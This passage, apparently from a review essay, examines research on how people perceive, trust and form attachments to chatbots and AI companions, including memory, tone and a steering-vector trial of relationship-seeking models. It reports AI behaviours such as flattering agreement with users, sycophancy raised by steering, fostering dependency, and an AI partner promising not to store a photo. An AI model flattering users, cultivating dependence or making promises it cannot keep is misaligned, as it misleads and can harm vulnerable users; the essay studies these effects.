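| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |

The relational style had its largest effect on closeness and its smallest on trust. The effect on trust was also less certain. After accounting for how much the adolescents used AI and whether they had a diagnosis such as anxiety, Kim and colleagues list the differences in human-likeness, likeability and closeness as holding up, but do not list trust.

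They report that helpfulness did not differ between the styles, because the difference was not statistically significant in their analysis (p = .082). Yet it was larger than the difference in trust, which was significant. Given the number of adolescents and the spread of their scores, a direct comparison of the average helpfulness scores would also have been significant. The result probably depends on how the analysis adjusted for characteristics such as age and gender. It is safer to assume that the adolescents found the relational chatbot somewhat more helpful too.

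Unlike the other chatbot, the transparent one was both open about being an AI and rather stiff. It told the student, "While AI doesn't experience feelings, it knows being ignored can be upsetting." Adolescents may have disliked the stiffness rather than the reminder that it was an AI, and a chatbot could say in a friendlier way that it has no feelings. The adolescents were also reading about somebody else's problem. A teenager who is upset might respond more strongly to being told that someone cares, or might find it hollow.

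Among the 253 adolescents who expressed a preference, 67 per cent preferred the relational chatbot, 14 per cent the transparent one, and 19 per cent liked both equally. When parents chose for their child, 53 per cent picked the relational chatbot and 29 per cent the transparent one.

Adolescents who preferred the relational style had poorer family relationships, according to their parents, than those who preferred the transparent style or liked both. They also had poorer peer relationships than those who liked both. They reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent style. Their anxiety scores averaged 51, compared with 45 for the transparent group, on a scale where 50 is typical. Depressive symptoms did not differ reliably. Only about 35 adolescents preferred the transparent style, so comparisons with that group are imprecise. The study can't show whether troubled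 relationships make the relational style more attractive, or whether anxious adolescents both have more trouble in relationships and want more reassurance.

### Loneliness

Epley and his colleagues proposed that people see a person in a program because they need company. If so, lonely people should respond most to a relational style. The adolescents completed a social isolation questionnaire that closely resembles a standard loneliness scale. Those who preferred the relational chatbot averaged 16.8 on its 8-to-40 scale, and those who preferred the transparent one averaged 14.0. The difference is in the expected direction, but no two groups differed reliably once Kim and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

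They also cite earlier work in which young people who turned to chatbots for support were lonelier than those who did not. This could just mean that lonely people look for company. Someone may talk to a chatbot every evening because nobody else is free, yet be no more likely than other people to believe that it understands her. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure loneliness first, give everyone the same agent, and then ask participants how much of a mind they think it has.

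### Culture

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, who found that making a chatbot more human-like did not increase trust overall, also asked 1,100 people in ten countries how human an ordinary chatbot seemed. Participants talked to GPT-4o in their own language for about four minutes. The researchers had instructed the chatbot not to pretend to be human.

People in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the chatbot 3.98 out of 5 for human-likeness on average, compared with 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Japan was in the lower group, although some researchers had expected Japanese people to see machines as more human-like because of religious traditions that attribute spirit to objects. People in some countries give higher ratings on questionnaires of any kind, which may explain part of the gap.

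Heavy and light users of AI found the chatbot about equally human-like, which is some evidence against the idea that people stop seeing chatbots as human once they get used to them. Ratings of human-likeness rose with age up to a point and then fell. The rise is consistent with the experiment by Cohn and colleagues, in which Generation Z gave a language model lower ratings.

Three-quarters of participants rated the chatbot as conscious when asked in a questionnaire. But when they described in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 1 in 200 mentioned consciousness. They talked about how the conversation flowed (32 per cent), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24 per cent) and how fast it replied (23 per cent). Many people may never have considered whether the chatbot was conscious until they were asked.

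In the later experiment with 2,400 people, the most human-like version of the chatbot seemed more human to people in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but had no clear effect in Egypt, India or Japan. Limited room for ratings to rise doesn't fully explain this difference, because ratings were already higher in Brazil than in Japan. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues report that effects on trust also varied between countries, so the lack of an overall effect may conceal gains in some and losses in others. They treat the comparisons between countries as exploratory, since each version of the chatbot had only about 100 users per country.

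### What an agent can adapt

An adaptive agent can change which facts it uses about a person, its tone, the personality it presents and the opinions it gives, and people can interpret each change in more than one way. When Hanna's chatbot brings up her knee trouble in March, she may think that it cares about her or just that it keeps good records. She may also wonder who else can read them. If it starts to write short, joking messages like hers, she may feel understood or mimicked. If it becomes more cautious after she is injured, she may credit its good judgement, but if it becomes tender the week her subscription is due, she will probably suspect the company's motives. If it stops objecting to the race after she argues with it, it may have taken her argument seriously or it may be telling her what she wants to hear.

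Care and surveillance are hardest to tell apart when an agent remembers what a user said, because both require paying attention to someone and keeping track of their words. *Not Forgotten* (Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues, 2026) cites Dorri and Zwick's idea of a "memory power asymmetry", in which the agent keeps a complete record while the user forgets. Even a friend would be hard to like if they repeated every careless thing someone had said over several months.

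### Chatbots that refer back to earlier conversations

Cox and colleagues tested whether people mind a chatbot quoting them. They had 169 people tell a chatbot about their flossing once a week for three weeks. One version mentioned earlier conversations only in general terms, another quoted the user exactly ("Last week you said 'My teeth sometimes hurt when I floss'"), and a third paraphrased what the user had said.

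By the third week, people found the two versions of the chatbot that referred back to what they had said more engaging and intelligent than the one that did not. Only the version that paraphrased them also seemed more competent. But people did not want to continue with any one version more than the others. People whom the chatbot quoted exactly worried more that it was collecting too much information about them.

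All three versions had stored users' answers, so the exact quotations could only have made the storage more obvious. The evidence for this concern is also modest, since only one of the six privacy questions showed a reliable difference and average concern was below the midpoint of the scale in every group. Most people have little to hide about flossing. A chatbot that quoted someone's account of her drinking might cause much more alarm, even if it had permission to store it.

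### Memory and the impression of being remembered

People can feel remembered by an agent that has no memory of them, or fail to notice when an agent does remember them. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, tested how people respond when a chatbot only promises to remember them. In the study, 127 people in the United States talked to a chatbot on two days. The chatbot introduced itself either as a companion who would remember them or as a stranger who would not. It asked about hobbies in one conversation and about loneliness and lost relationships in the other.

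When the questions about loneliness came first, people felt less comfortable answering the supposed companion than the stranger (5.20 vs. 5.92 out of 7). Participants hadn't yet told either chatbot anything it could remember, so the use of memory can't have caused this difference. When the conversation about hobbies came first, people were about equally comfortable discussing loneliness with either chatbot the next day, and they enjoyed talking to the companion more. One participant said that starting with "safe/easy" subjects had helped them open up.

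However, the chatbot also introduced itself as either a companion or a stranger, and the stranger added that forgetting would help it stay "judgement free". Some people may have been responding to these words rather than to the promise of memory. On the second day, the companion also displayed the previous conversation, so people could see evidence of its memory.

Aschenbrenner and colleagues used real information about people who had not talked with the robot before. They asked 43 people, mostly students, for their name and five preferences, such as their favourite comfort food, and entered the answers into the memory of a robot head called Kim. A week later, each person watched two videos of the robot answering the same six prompts, one with the memory and one without. The robot might suggest ordering pizza without the memory, but ramen with it, adding, "You mentioned it's your go-to comfort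 meal."

Participants rated the robot with memory as more trustworthy and warmer, by 0.62 and 0.56 standard deviations, but no more disturbing. "Trustworthy" was one of four adjectives on a sociability scale, alongside "warm", "likeable" and "friendly", so the result may reflect perceived goodwill more than willingness to depend on the robot. The robot with memory also made better suggestions, such as ramen for someone who loves ramen, which may partly explain its higher ratings. Each person saw both versions and could easily notice what memory added, whereas ordinary users seldom see what their chatbot would have said without it.

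A much larger trial at Google DeepMind gave each person only one version. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire completed beforehand, and the third's had no information about them.

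People in the first two groups noticed the difference and felt that the model knew them much better, but they felt hardly any closer to it. Average closeness was 4.18 with memory, 4.22 with the questionnaire and 4.16 with neither. They also did not find the model more competent or creepier. Closeness rose over the five days in all three groups, so contact with the model seems to have mattered more than whether it remembered anything. Memory may still change how people see an agent in other ways. Akbulut and colleagues note that in an earlier trial by Hannah Kirk and her colleagues, memory made people see an AI more as a friend than as a tool.

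After the first day, people in both personalised groups reported being less inclined to take the model's advice than those whose model had no information about them. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resent a system that seems to know them before they have built any rapport. But on the first day, the model in the memory group had no information about its users either, only the same instructions on tailoring its replies as the model in the questionnaire group. A model told to tailor its replies without any information about the user might well sound presumptuous, and the researchers acknowledge that the instructions may explain the result.

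Memory also affected how much people disclosed about themselves. The number of disclosures rose over the days in every group, and it rose faster in the memory group, but that group did not describe its conversations as deeper or more intimate than the others did. The extra disclosures may have been trivial, or people may not have noticed how much they were disclosing. In the companion-app interviews, some users did pay attention to this and managed what their companion could remember, to control what it "knew" about them.

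At the end of the trial, participants decided whether to accept the model's suggestions for new uses of a household object. The memory group accepted somewhat more of the plausible suggestions than the group without personalisation, but no more of the impossible ones. The difference for plausible suggestions comes from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for the number of tests, so it may be due to chance.

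### When an agent changes its mind

Users have the most reason to question an agent's motives when it adapts its opinions to theirs. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot that either changed its opinion to match the user's or kept presenting both sides. Its tone was either neutral or very complimentary.

Agreeing with the user made a complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and lowered trust, but it made a neutral chatbot seem more authentic and raised trust. Sun and Wang suggest that people take one pleasing signal at face value but start to suspect a strategy when two come together. If Hanna's chatbot tells her that a slow jog is a wonderfully thoughtful plan, she may realise that it is flattering her. If it says only that, on reflection, a slow jog should be fine, she may think it has listened. Neither reply makes the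 jog any safer for her knee, but the neutral one is harder to recognise as an attempt to please her.

A chatbot can also switch sides to keep disagreeing with the user. In Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, 83 students discussed whether economic growth can help protect the environment. Their chatbot always opposed them, always supported them or gave arguments for both sides. The opposing chatbot was supposed to disagree with the student's current view, even if the student switched sides.

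| Chatbot | Trust (out of 7) | Students who changed their opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Gave both sides | 5.49 | 31% |
| Always supported the student | 5.17 | 33% |
| Always opposed the student | 4.56 | 59% |

Song and colleagues attribute some of the distrust of the opposing chatbot to its changes of position. The evidence is slight, because only two of its 27 users mentioned inconsistency. One of them complained that "it changed its opinion to mine", although it was designed to do the reverse. The experiment had no opposing chatbot that kept the same position throughout, so the students may have trusted this one less simply because it disagreed with them. Three found it pushy or rigid. The trust measure also covered whether the chatbot seemed objective and free of a "hidden agenda", which favours a chatbot that gives both sides.

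Students changed their opinions most often after talking to the chatbot they trusted least, which opposed their views, although only the difference from the balanced chatbot was statistically reliable. Distrust need not have made the opposing chatbot persuasive. One that always agrees gives nobody a reason to switch sides, and a student can doubt a chatbot's motives but still be unable to answer its argument.

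## How does a relationship with an agent become close?

In the Google DeepMind trial, people came to feel closer to a language model over five days whether or not it remembered anything about them. Theories of how closeness develops long predate language models, and include one about friends and couples and another about audiences and the performers they watch.

### Friends, couples and television presenters

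Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor's social penetration theory, set out in 1973, holds that two people grow closer by gradually telling each other more about themselves. They start with subjects they would discuss with anyone, then talk about more parts of their lives and share things they tell few others. Suppose Hanna joins a running club. In the first week, she and a new running partner compare training plans. A month later, he mentions that he took up running to stop drinking, and she tells him about her divorce. If he had asked about her marriage on the first run, she would have thought him intrusive.

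When one person discloses something personal, the other tends to disclose something of similar depth, and a program can make disclosures too. Bickmore and Cassell, in *Relational Agents* (2001), describe an experiment by Moon in which a computer disclosed steadily more intimate things about itself. People told it more intimate things, found it more attractive and became more likely to buy a product from it.

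Between people, confiding also takes trust, because the listener could laugh or repeat the secret. The computer risked nothing by its disclosures, and users may feel that they risk little by confiding in a chatbot. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had had a romance with an AI companion as young adults. One, a man in rural Brazil, had confided in a girlfriend and then found that his whole social circle knew. He felt safer confiding in ChatGPT because something like his snoring would be big news to his friends but "nothing" to a big company. People who feel this way can tell a chatbot something very private in the first conversation, without much closeness or trust.

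Parasocial relationships are one-sided bonds that people form with media figures. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea in 1956 to explain why radio and television audiences felt they knew the performers. A viewer may think of a presenter as an old friend even though the presenter doesn't know the viewer exists.

Unlike a television presenter, an agent replies to each user, and its reply depends on what the user says. The bond can still be one-sided. An 18-year-old interviewed by Chen and Hiniker called his relationship "mostly one-sided" because he did most of the talking and never really asked how his companion felt. A television audience, by contrast, only listens. *AI-RP* (2026) proposes a separate framework for relationships with chatbots, based on observable communication.

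### Early agents that made small talk

Bickmore and Cassell built something close to social penetration theory into software. REA, short for "Real Estate Agent", was a life-sized animated figure on a projection screen that interviewed people about the home they wanted to buy. The program kept a running estimate of its closeness to the user as a single number, and each topic required a minimum closeness. If the number was too low for a sensitive question, such as one about money, REA could first talk about the weather or tell a story about the laboratory. After many of these remarks, it registered that the user had replied but ignored what they said.

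Bickmore and Cassell found that small talk increased trust among people who tended to be extroverted, but they did not find this for everyone. This suggests that REA's estimate of closeness could rise without the user trusting the agent more.

Bickmore and Rosalind Picard later tested a longer relationship. In an experiment reported in 2005, they asked 101 people to use an exercise programme every day for a month. Some had an animated adviser called Laura that made small talk and showed empathy, while others had a Laura that discussed only exercise. After four weeks, people liked and trusted the sociable Laura more and were keener to keep working with her, but they did not exercise more. The students in Lausanne who felt appreciated by their virtual workout partner did not walk more either.

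### Why did feelings fade for Mitsuku and grow for Replika?

In a 2021 study by Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis, 118 people chatted seven times over three weeks with Mitsuku, a chatbot that picked its replies using hand-written rules. Their feelings towards it faded as the conversations went on. The same year, Marita Skjuve and colleagues published interviews with 18 users of the companion app Replika, whose relationships with it had grown much as social penetration theory describes. They began with superficial chats, often out of curiosity, and came to trust Replika and confide in it. Some later talked to it less but still valued the relationship.

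The studies may disagree because they included different people. Skjuve and colleagues interviewed people who already considered Replika a friend, whereas Croes and Antheunis followed people who had been asked to talk to Mitsuku. Suppose 1,000 people try a companion app, 900 get bored and 100 grow fond of it. A study that follows all 1,000 will probably find that feelings fade on average, while a study that interviews only the 100 will find that they grow.

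The chatbots also differed. Replika's makers designed it to be a companion, while seven conversations may be enough to make a rule-based chatbot feel repetitive. But a better chatbot doesn't guarantee a bond. Snapchat's My AI runs on a large language model, yet Landerberg and colleagues found no strong bonds among their participants, who had little experience with it. Its friendly questions, which are supposed to bring people closer, made one participant suspicious, and she described it as "pretending to be your friend but trying to figure you out".

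The DeepMind trial suggests that the technology and the subject do matter somewhat, because its participants were also recruited and still came to feel closer to a model that talked with them about their relationships. But higher closeness ratings after five days are far from the friendships described in the Replika interviews.

### From seeing a mind to feeling attached

In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed a single sequence connecting these ideas. In their model, people first form an impression of an agent's mind and character. This impression affects how much talking to the agent feels like being with someone they know, which the researchers call parasocial experience. That feeling affects how much people engage with the agent and how much they tell it, which then affects how attached to it or dependent on it they become.

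They surveyed 303 US adults who used Replika or Character.AI and measured each step in several ways, which gave 840 possible chains from first step to last. Every chain was statistically significant except the 140 that involved how positive or negative people's disclosures were.

Hwang and colleagues then compared the measures within each step and found that perceived agency, the capacity to think, plan and communicate, was the most consistent predictor of parasocial experience, ahead of human-likeness and the capacity to feel. Feeling as if they were with a friend was the most consistent predictor of users' engagement and disclosure, and engagement was the most consistent predictor of attachment and dependence.

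The agency result resembles the findings on advice, where perceived intelligence mattered more than perceived feeling. But the survey's agency scale included the statement that the companion "can convey thoughts or feelings to others". Someone who agrees with this may be thinking of an affectionate companion rather than a clever one.

Engagement predicted attachment even among people who disclosed the same amount, which seems hard to explain with social penetration theory. Hwang and colleagues suggest that companionship may deepen through continued conversation alone. However, their definition of engagement includes mutual disclosure of information, so engagement and disclosure are hard to separate.

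The survey can't show which step came first, because people answered all the questions at the same time. The same correlations could arise if the sequence ran backwards. People who are attached to a companion would talk to it more, come to feel that they were with a friend, and then credit it with more of a mind. Enthusiasm could also raise every rating, which would explain why nearly all the chains were significant. When Hwang and colleagues swapped the two middle steps, about half the chains stopped being significant. This is some support for their order, but they did not test the whole sequence in reverse. They acknowledge that they can't draw strong conclusions about causes from their data.

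### Four weeks with a plain chatbot

In a second study, 110 of these users talked once a week to Study Bot, a chatbot running on GPT-4.1. It had no other name and no backstory, but its instructions described it as an AI companion that listens. From the second week, it could draw on earlier conversations.

People who rated their own companion highly on a measure also tended to rate Study Bot highly on it. They may have carried over their expectations, or they may give chatbots high ratings in general. The table shows how much higher participants rated their own companion than Study Bot. Most measures used a seven-point scale.

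| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived agency | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Feeling of being with a friend | 0.56 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Engagement | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Depth of disclosure | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Intensity of the relationship | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that people's views of Study Bot converged on their views of their own companions from the third week. The gaps between the two shrank after the second week, but mostly just returned to about their original size. People felt no more like they were with a friend in week four than in week one. The clearest exception is depth of disclosure, where the gap fell from 0.96 to 0.54, the kind of change social penetration theory predicts. In week four, 9 of the 22 measures still showed a statistically reliable difference.

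The researchers fitted a U-shaped curve to the weekly ratings and projected that most of the gaps between Study Bot and participants' own companions would close within a few more conversations. The curve is a poor guide to later ratings, because if it continued, people would soon rate Study Bot above their own companions, and by an ever wider margin. In addition, 26 of the 110 participants had left by week four, and those less engaged with Study Bot were more likely to leave. Their departure could have raised the later ratings even if nobody grew fonder of it.

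Hwang and colleagues found the same sequence, from perceived agency to attachment, in each week's answers. They did not test whether people who saw more agency in one week became more attached in the next, which would have been better evidence of cause. The participants also had more than a month of chat records with their existing companions, so they already knew how to talk to a companion and presumably liked doing so. The study therefore shows how people with one companion respond to another, but provides little evidence of how a first bond forms.

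A stronger test would recruit people who had never used a companion chatbot and randomly vary how much agency it seemed to have. Some could get a chatbot that only answers, and others one that also brings up its own topics, as Day did when it said it was bored.

### Romantic relationships with AI

*Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 people about romances they had formed with AI. Sixteen had entered the relationship out of curiosity, and only one had set out to date an AI. One woman asked ChatGPT for workout advice and ended up discussing her unhappy marriage. She later bought the wedding rings that her AI partner picked, and she avoids wearing hers when her husband is at home.

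In Chen and Hiniker's interviews, young adults more often said they had been lonely, stressed by exams or unhappy with their families. The accounts are compatible, since someone may try a chatbot out of curiosity and keep talking to it because nobody else is around. Nine of Ma and colleagues' participants also felt lonely or lacked emotional support. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) surveyed 277 companion users and found that loneliness predicted intimacy with the AI, though the link depended on users' age and how insecure they were in relationships. But the survey was taken at one time, so it can't show whether the loneliness came before the intimacy.

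All 17 people in the study by Ma and colleagues said they had shared more as they grew closer to their AI partner. This fits social penetration theory, but the interviews were partly built around that theory. The researchers explained the stages of a relationship to participants and suggested identifying each stage by signs such as trust and the sensitivity of what they shared. People who judge a relationship's intimacy partly by how sensitive their disclosures are will naturally report that intimacy and disclosure grew together.

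One man said that he and his AI partner first talked mostly about "herself and her mind", and that he then told her his first name, age and country. Another had several AI girlfriends and played a character with most of them, but talked about his real life to the one he found most attractive. A woman hesitated to send her AI partner a photo because of privacy, but sent it after the partner told her that it wouldn't store the picture. Her trust in her partner led her to rely on a promise it couldn't guarantee, because a chatbot doesn't control what its company stores.

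Closeness also grew through routine. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants went from chatting for about two hours to chatting all day, and another texted his companion over breakfast and got reminders to wear sunscreen. A third said her companion's constant availability spared her the anxiety of waiting for friends to reply. Several were relieved that they could talk about their problems without the fear of burdening someone, which usually limits what people tell their friends.

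These relationships could also become less close. Of the 16 participants, seven had broken up with their companion, and five of those had gone back. One man no longer needed his companion once his exams were over. Another stopped telling his companion about arguments with his mother because it kept losing track and he would have had to explain everything again. Others grieved when an update changed their companion. Both studies recruited mainly through online communities, including ones for users of companion apps. Like the Replika interviews, they describe people who formed a bond, so they can't show how often that happens.

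### Is it attachment?

Researchers often call these bonds attachment, a term with a stricter meaning in psychology. John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain the tie between infants and their caregivers. People turn to an attachment figure when upset (a "safe haven") and gain the confidence to explore from that figure's support (a "secure base"). They try to stay close to the figure and become distressed when separated. According to *Human-AI attachment*, some scholars think research on AI should keep to this definition.

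Many relationships with agents don't become close. Silicon Canals, a news site, reports on a 2026 survey of 7,027 people in four countries in which at least a third reported one or more "attachment-related behaviours". These included missing a chatbot and choosing it first to share secrets with, but also using polite language. Politeness is weak evidence of attachment, since Stanford students in the 1990s were polite to a tutoring program after one lesson.

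Questionnaires vary too. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial from October 2026, describes a 15-item scale that measures emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for AI. But someone could believe that people should treat AI decently without feeling close to one. *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions* found that Chinese users who talked to their companions more often were more attached to them. Frequency of use is still a poor measure of attachment. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that people who use an agent equally often may just enjoy it or may depend on it to manage their emotions.

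Julian De Freitas, who led the study of manipulative goodbyes, thinks attachment theory applies to AI companions. According to Harvard D3, he calls them "hyper attachment objects" because they are always available, affirm the user and carry little risk of rejection. In one study, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. Users of a general-purpose assistant felt less close to it than to the people in their lives.

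Some of Chen and Hiniker's participants came nearer to meeting Bowlby's criteria, which require more than feeling close to a companion. They turned to their companions when distressed, and one said she couldn't stay broken up with hers for even a few days. There is less evidence that a companion acts as a secure base for exploring. Some participants said the relationship gave them the confidence to wait for a human partner who would treat them well, but another gave up video games and calls with friends to spend her evenings texting her companion.

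The woman who couldn't stay broken up with her companion also said that doing without it was "like taking drugs". Many researchers use the language of addiction too. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* found that five of eight studies of emotional dependence on AI used addiction frameworks even though they were examining something more like attachment. According to *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a 2026 review, the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on AI companions as a clinical disorder. Some users may still be attached or addicted, but one-time surveys and interviews about the past are weak tests of either.

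A better test of attachment would be whether another agent can take the companion's place. Children don't accept another adult in place of a parent, however kind, and someone who is attached to a companion shouldn't be satisfied with an equally capable chatbot. By week four, people still didn't feel the same about Study Bot as about their own companions. If they had, that would have been evidence against attachment in the strict sense. One of the widest remaining gaps was in the intensity of the relationship, which people rated through statements such as "My AI companion is irreplaceable to me". They had talked to Study Bot only four times, though, which may have been too few for the gap to close.

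## What do weeks of contact change?

The people who talked to Study Bot already had companions, and the Google DeepMind trial varied what a model knew about its users, not how much it encouraged a bond. Neither study could separate the effect of repeated contact from the effect of an agent that encourages a bond. Doing so requires randomly varying the agent's manner and following people for weeks. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that did this with 3,534 UK adults.

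### Turning relationship-seeking up and down

When a language model processes text, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations, which change from layer to layer until the model produces its next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model's behaviour in a particular direction:

steered activation = original activation + strength × vector

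Kirk and colleagues trained their vector on about 16,000 pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair seeking a relationship and the other avoiding it. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it, as a negative strength does, made the relationship-avoiding ones more likely. The relationship-seeking replies included humour, gradual disclosures about the model and claims of lived experience.

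The researchers applied the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, at strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. A strength of 0 leaves the model unchanged. If Hanna mentioned her knee, the version at −1 might list common causes of knee pain, while the version at 1 might say how much it had been hoping she would get to race and that it knows what a bad knee feels like.

Instructing a model to be friendly or formal is simpler than steering it, but users can undo such instructions by asking for a different style. When the researchers simulated these requests, instructed models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. The steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point, although this test used stronger steering than the trial did. In a preliminary study, 297 people found that the model seemed more relationship-seeking as the steering got stronger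 but stayed about equally coherent.

Steering also made the model more sycophantic, raising its score on sycophancy tests from 37 per cent at a strength of −1.5 to 89 per cent at 1.5. So people who got a friendlier model probably also got one that agreed with them more, and we can't tell from the trial which of the two they were responding to.

### Four weeks of daily conversations

In the main study, 1,996 people talked to one of the five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person a version and a type of conversation. Half discussed emotional and personal matters, such as health, work and relationships, while the other half debated UK policy with a model that argued in favour of it. For half the participants, the model received summaries of their earlier conversations, and for the rest it started afresh each day. About 91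 per cent finished the study, and people were no more likely to drop out of one group than another.

Participants rated the model after each conversation and, every Friday, answered questions about their relationship with it. The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones, and emotional topics with policy debates. Differences are in points on 0–100 scales.

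| Rating | Effect of relationship-seeking | Effect of emotional topics |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is more like a friend than a tool | 14.5 | 5.7 |
| AI seems conscious | 11.0 | 5.4 |
| Feeling understood | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Engaging | 7.4 | No clear effect |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 | 7.5 |
| Likeable | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| Reliance, as reported by participants | 2.7 | 8.6 |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 | 6.7 |
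| Helpful | No clear effect | −4.3 |

A relationship-seeking manner most affected whether people saw the agent as a friend, although the average participant still considered it more of a tool. The manner did not affect how helpful people found the agent. Similarly, in the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, warmth increased perceived human-likeness more than perceived usefulness.

The effect on reliance was small and only just statistically significant. The measure also combined two statements, one about wishing to discuss problems or decisions with the AI between sessions and one about having used its information or acted on its advice that week. Someone can wish for a conversation without following any advice, and people may misremember what they acted on.

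Emotional topics had a larger effect on reported reliance, even though people found those conversations less helpful. Perhaps this is because advice about sleep or a difficult boss is easier to act on than an argument about UK policy. Kirk and colleagues also tested whether the model could change people's moral judgements or persuade them to donate part of a £5 bonus, but left those results for another paper. None of the outcomes they report measures trust.

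### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something, the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys. Kirk and colleagues wanted to know whether relationship-seeking agents could have a similar effect.

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. About half of this change came from people growing less interested in the relationship-seeking versions, and half from people warming to the relationship-avoiding ones. A company that asks users which reply they prefer after a single conversation would therefore overestimate how much they will value friendliness a month later. A more capable model might hold people's interest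 for longer than the one used here, Llama-3.1-70B, which is small by current standards. The researchers needed an open model because steering requires access to its activations.

People also felt less understood over the weeks, whichever version they used. The rating fell by an average of 1.7 points a week, and slightly faster with relationship-seeking versions. If participants were growing closer to the agent, social penetration theory would predict that they would feel more understood.

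The evidence that wanting grew is less clear. Each Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Relationship-seeking raised their sadness by 6 points overall. Sadness also rose by an average of 1.9 points a week over the month, and somewhat faster with relationship-seeking versions, but most of the rise came in the last week. Participants knew on earlier Fridays that they would talk to the agent again on Monday, but on the last Friday the conversations were ending for good, which may have made them sadder even if their attachment hadn't grown. To test this, researchers could end the conversations after one week for some people and after four for others, and compare how sad each group was on its last day.

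At the end of their study, Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to their AI or leave at once. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. About 44 per cent did so, and they had reported much more sadness about parting than those who left (66 points compared with 36). Goodbyes were most common with a moderately relationship-seeking agent but also fairly common with the most formal one, so the friendly and formal versions did not clearly differ on average. After saying goodbye, nearly 16 per cent of people felt more negative towards the most formal version, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent for the other versions.

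Some of these goodbyes may have been simple politeness, so Kirk and colleagues compared them with goodbyes in a separate study, in which 1,506 people talked to the model in just one session. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month, although the researchers describe this as people being twice as likely to do so. If 44 per cent said goodbye after a month, doubled odds imply about 28 per cent after a single session. The increase is substantial and suggests that the longer contact mattered. However, the researchers recruited people separately for the two studies instead of assigning them at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

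Finally, the researchers fitted a trend to each person's ratings over the month. Here, liking meant how likeable and engaging people found the agent, and wanting meant how sad they were when the week's conversations ended.

| Trend over four weeks | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Liking and wanting both rose | 45.2% |
| Liking fell and wanting rose | 23.0% |
| Liking and wanting both fell | 18.1% |
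| Liking rose and wanting fell | 13.8% |

Kirk and colleagues treat falling liking with rising wanting as a sign of dependency. They express the effect of the agent's manner as a "number needed to harm", a measure from epidemiology:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share affected in the exposed group − share affected in the comparison group)

For every 23 people who got a friendly, relationship-seeking agent instead of a formal, relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed this pattern, a difference of roughly 4 percentage points. The difference was larger when people discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking agent, compared with discussing policy with a relationship-avoiding one. In that comparison, about one more person in every 11 showed the pattern, or about 9 percentage points.

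"Harm" is a strong word for this pattern. The classification depends only on whether each trend went up or down, so it can include someone who liked the agent only slightly less and was only slightly sadder to finish. The sadness ratings also include that unusual last Friday. The pattern may be an early sign of dependency in some people, but most people who showed it may not have had a problem.

### Why did moderate friendliness have the largest effects?

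The version at strength 0.5 was the most engaging and the most like a friend, and it produced the most attachment and the strongest intentions to seek AI companionship. The version at strength 1 was friendlier but had smaller effects. Results from the preliminary study suggest that loss of coherence doesn't explain the smaller effects.

Kirk and colleagues compare the result to the uncanny valley, the unease people can feel at a robot that looks almost human. On this view, an agent that shows too much emotion or claims too much experience goes beyond what people will accept from software. They did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with two other findings. In the walking trial, some students dismissed the steps that Alex claimed to have taken, and Sun and Wang found that agreement lowered trust in a chatbot that was already complimentary. Hanna may enjoy a little sympathy about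 her knee, but if the chatbot says its own knee hurts too, she knows the claim is false.

A better test would vary the parts of relationship-seeking separately. For example, one agent could be very warm but never claim lived experience, and another could make such claims without being especially warm. If only the claims put people off, an agent could become much warmer before it lost its appeal.

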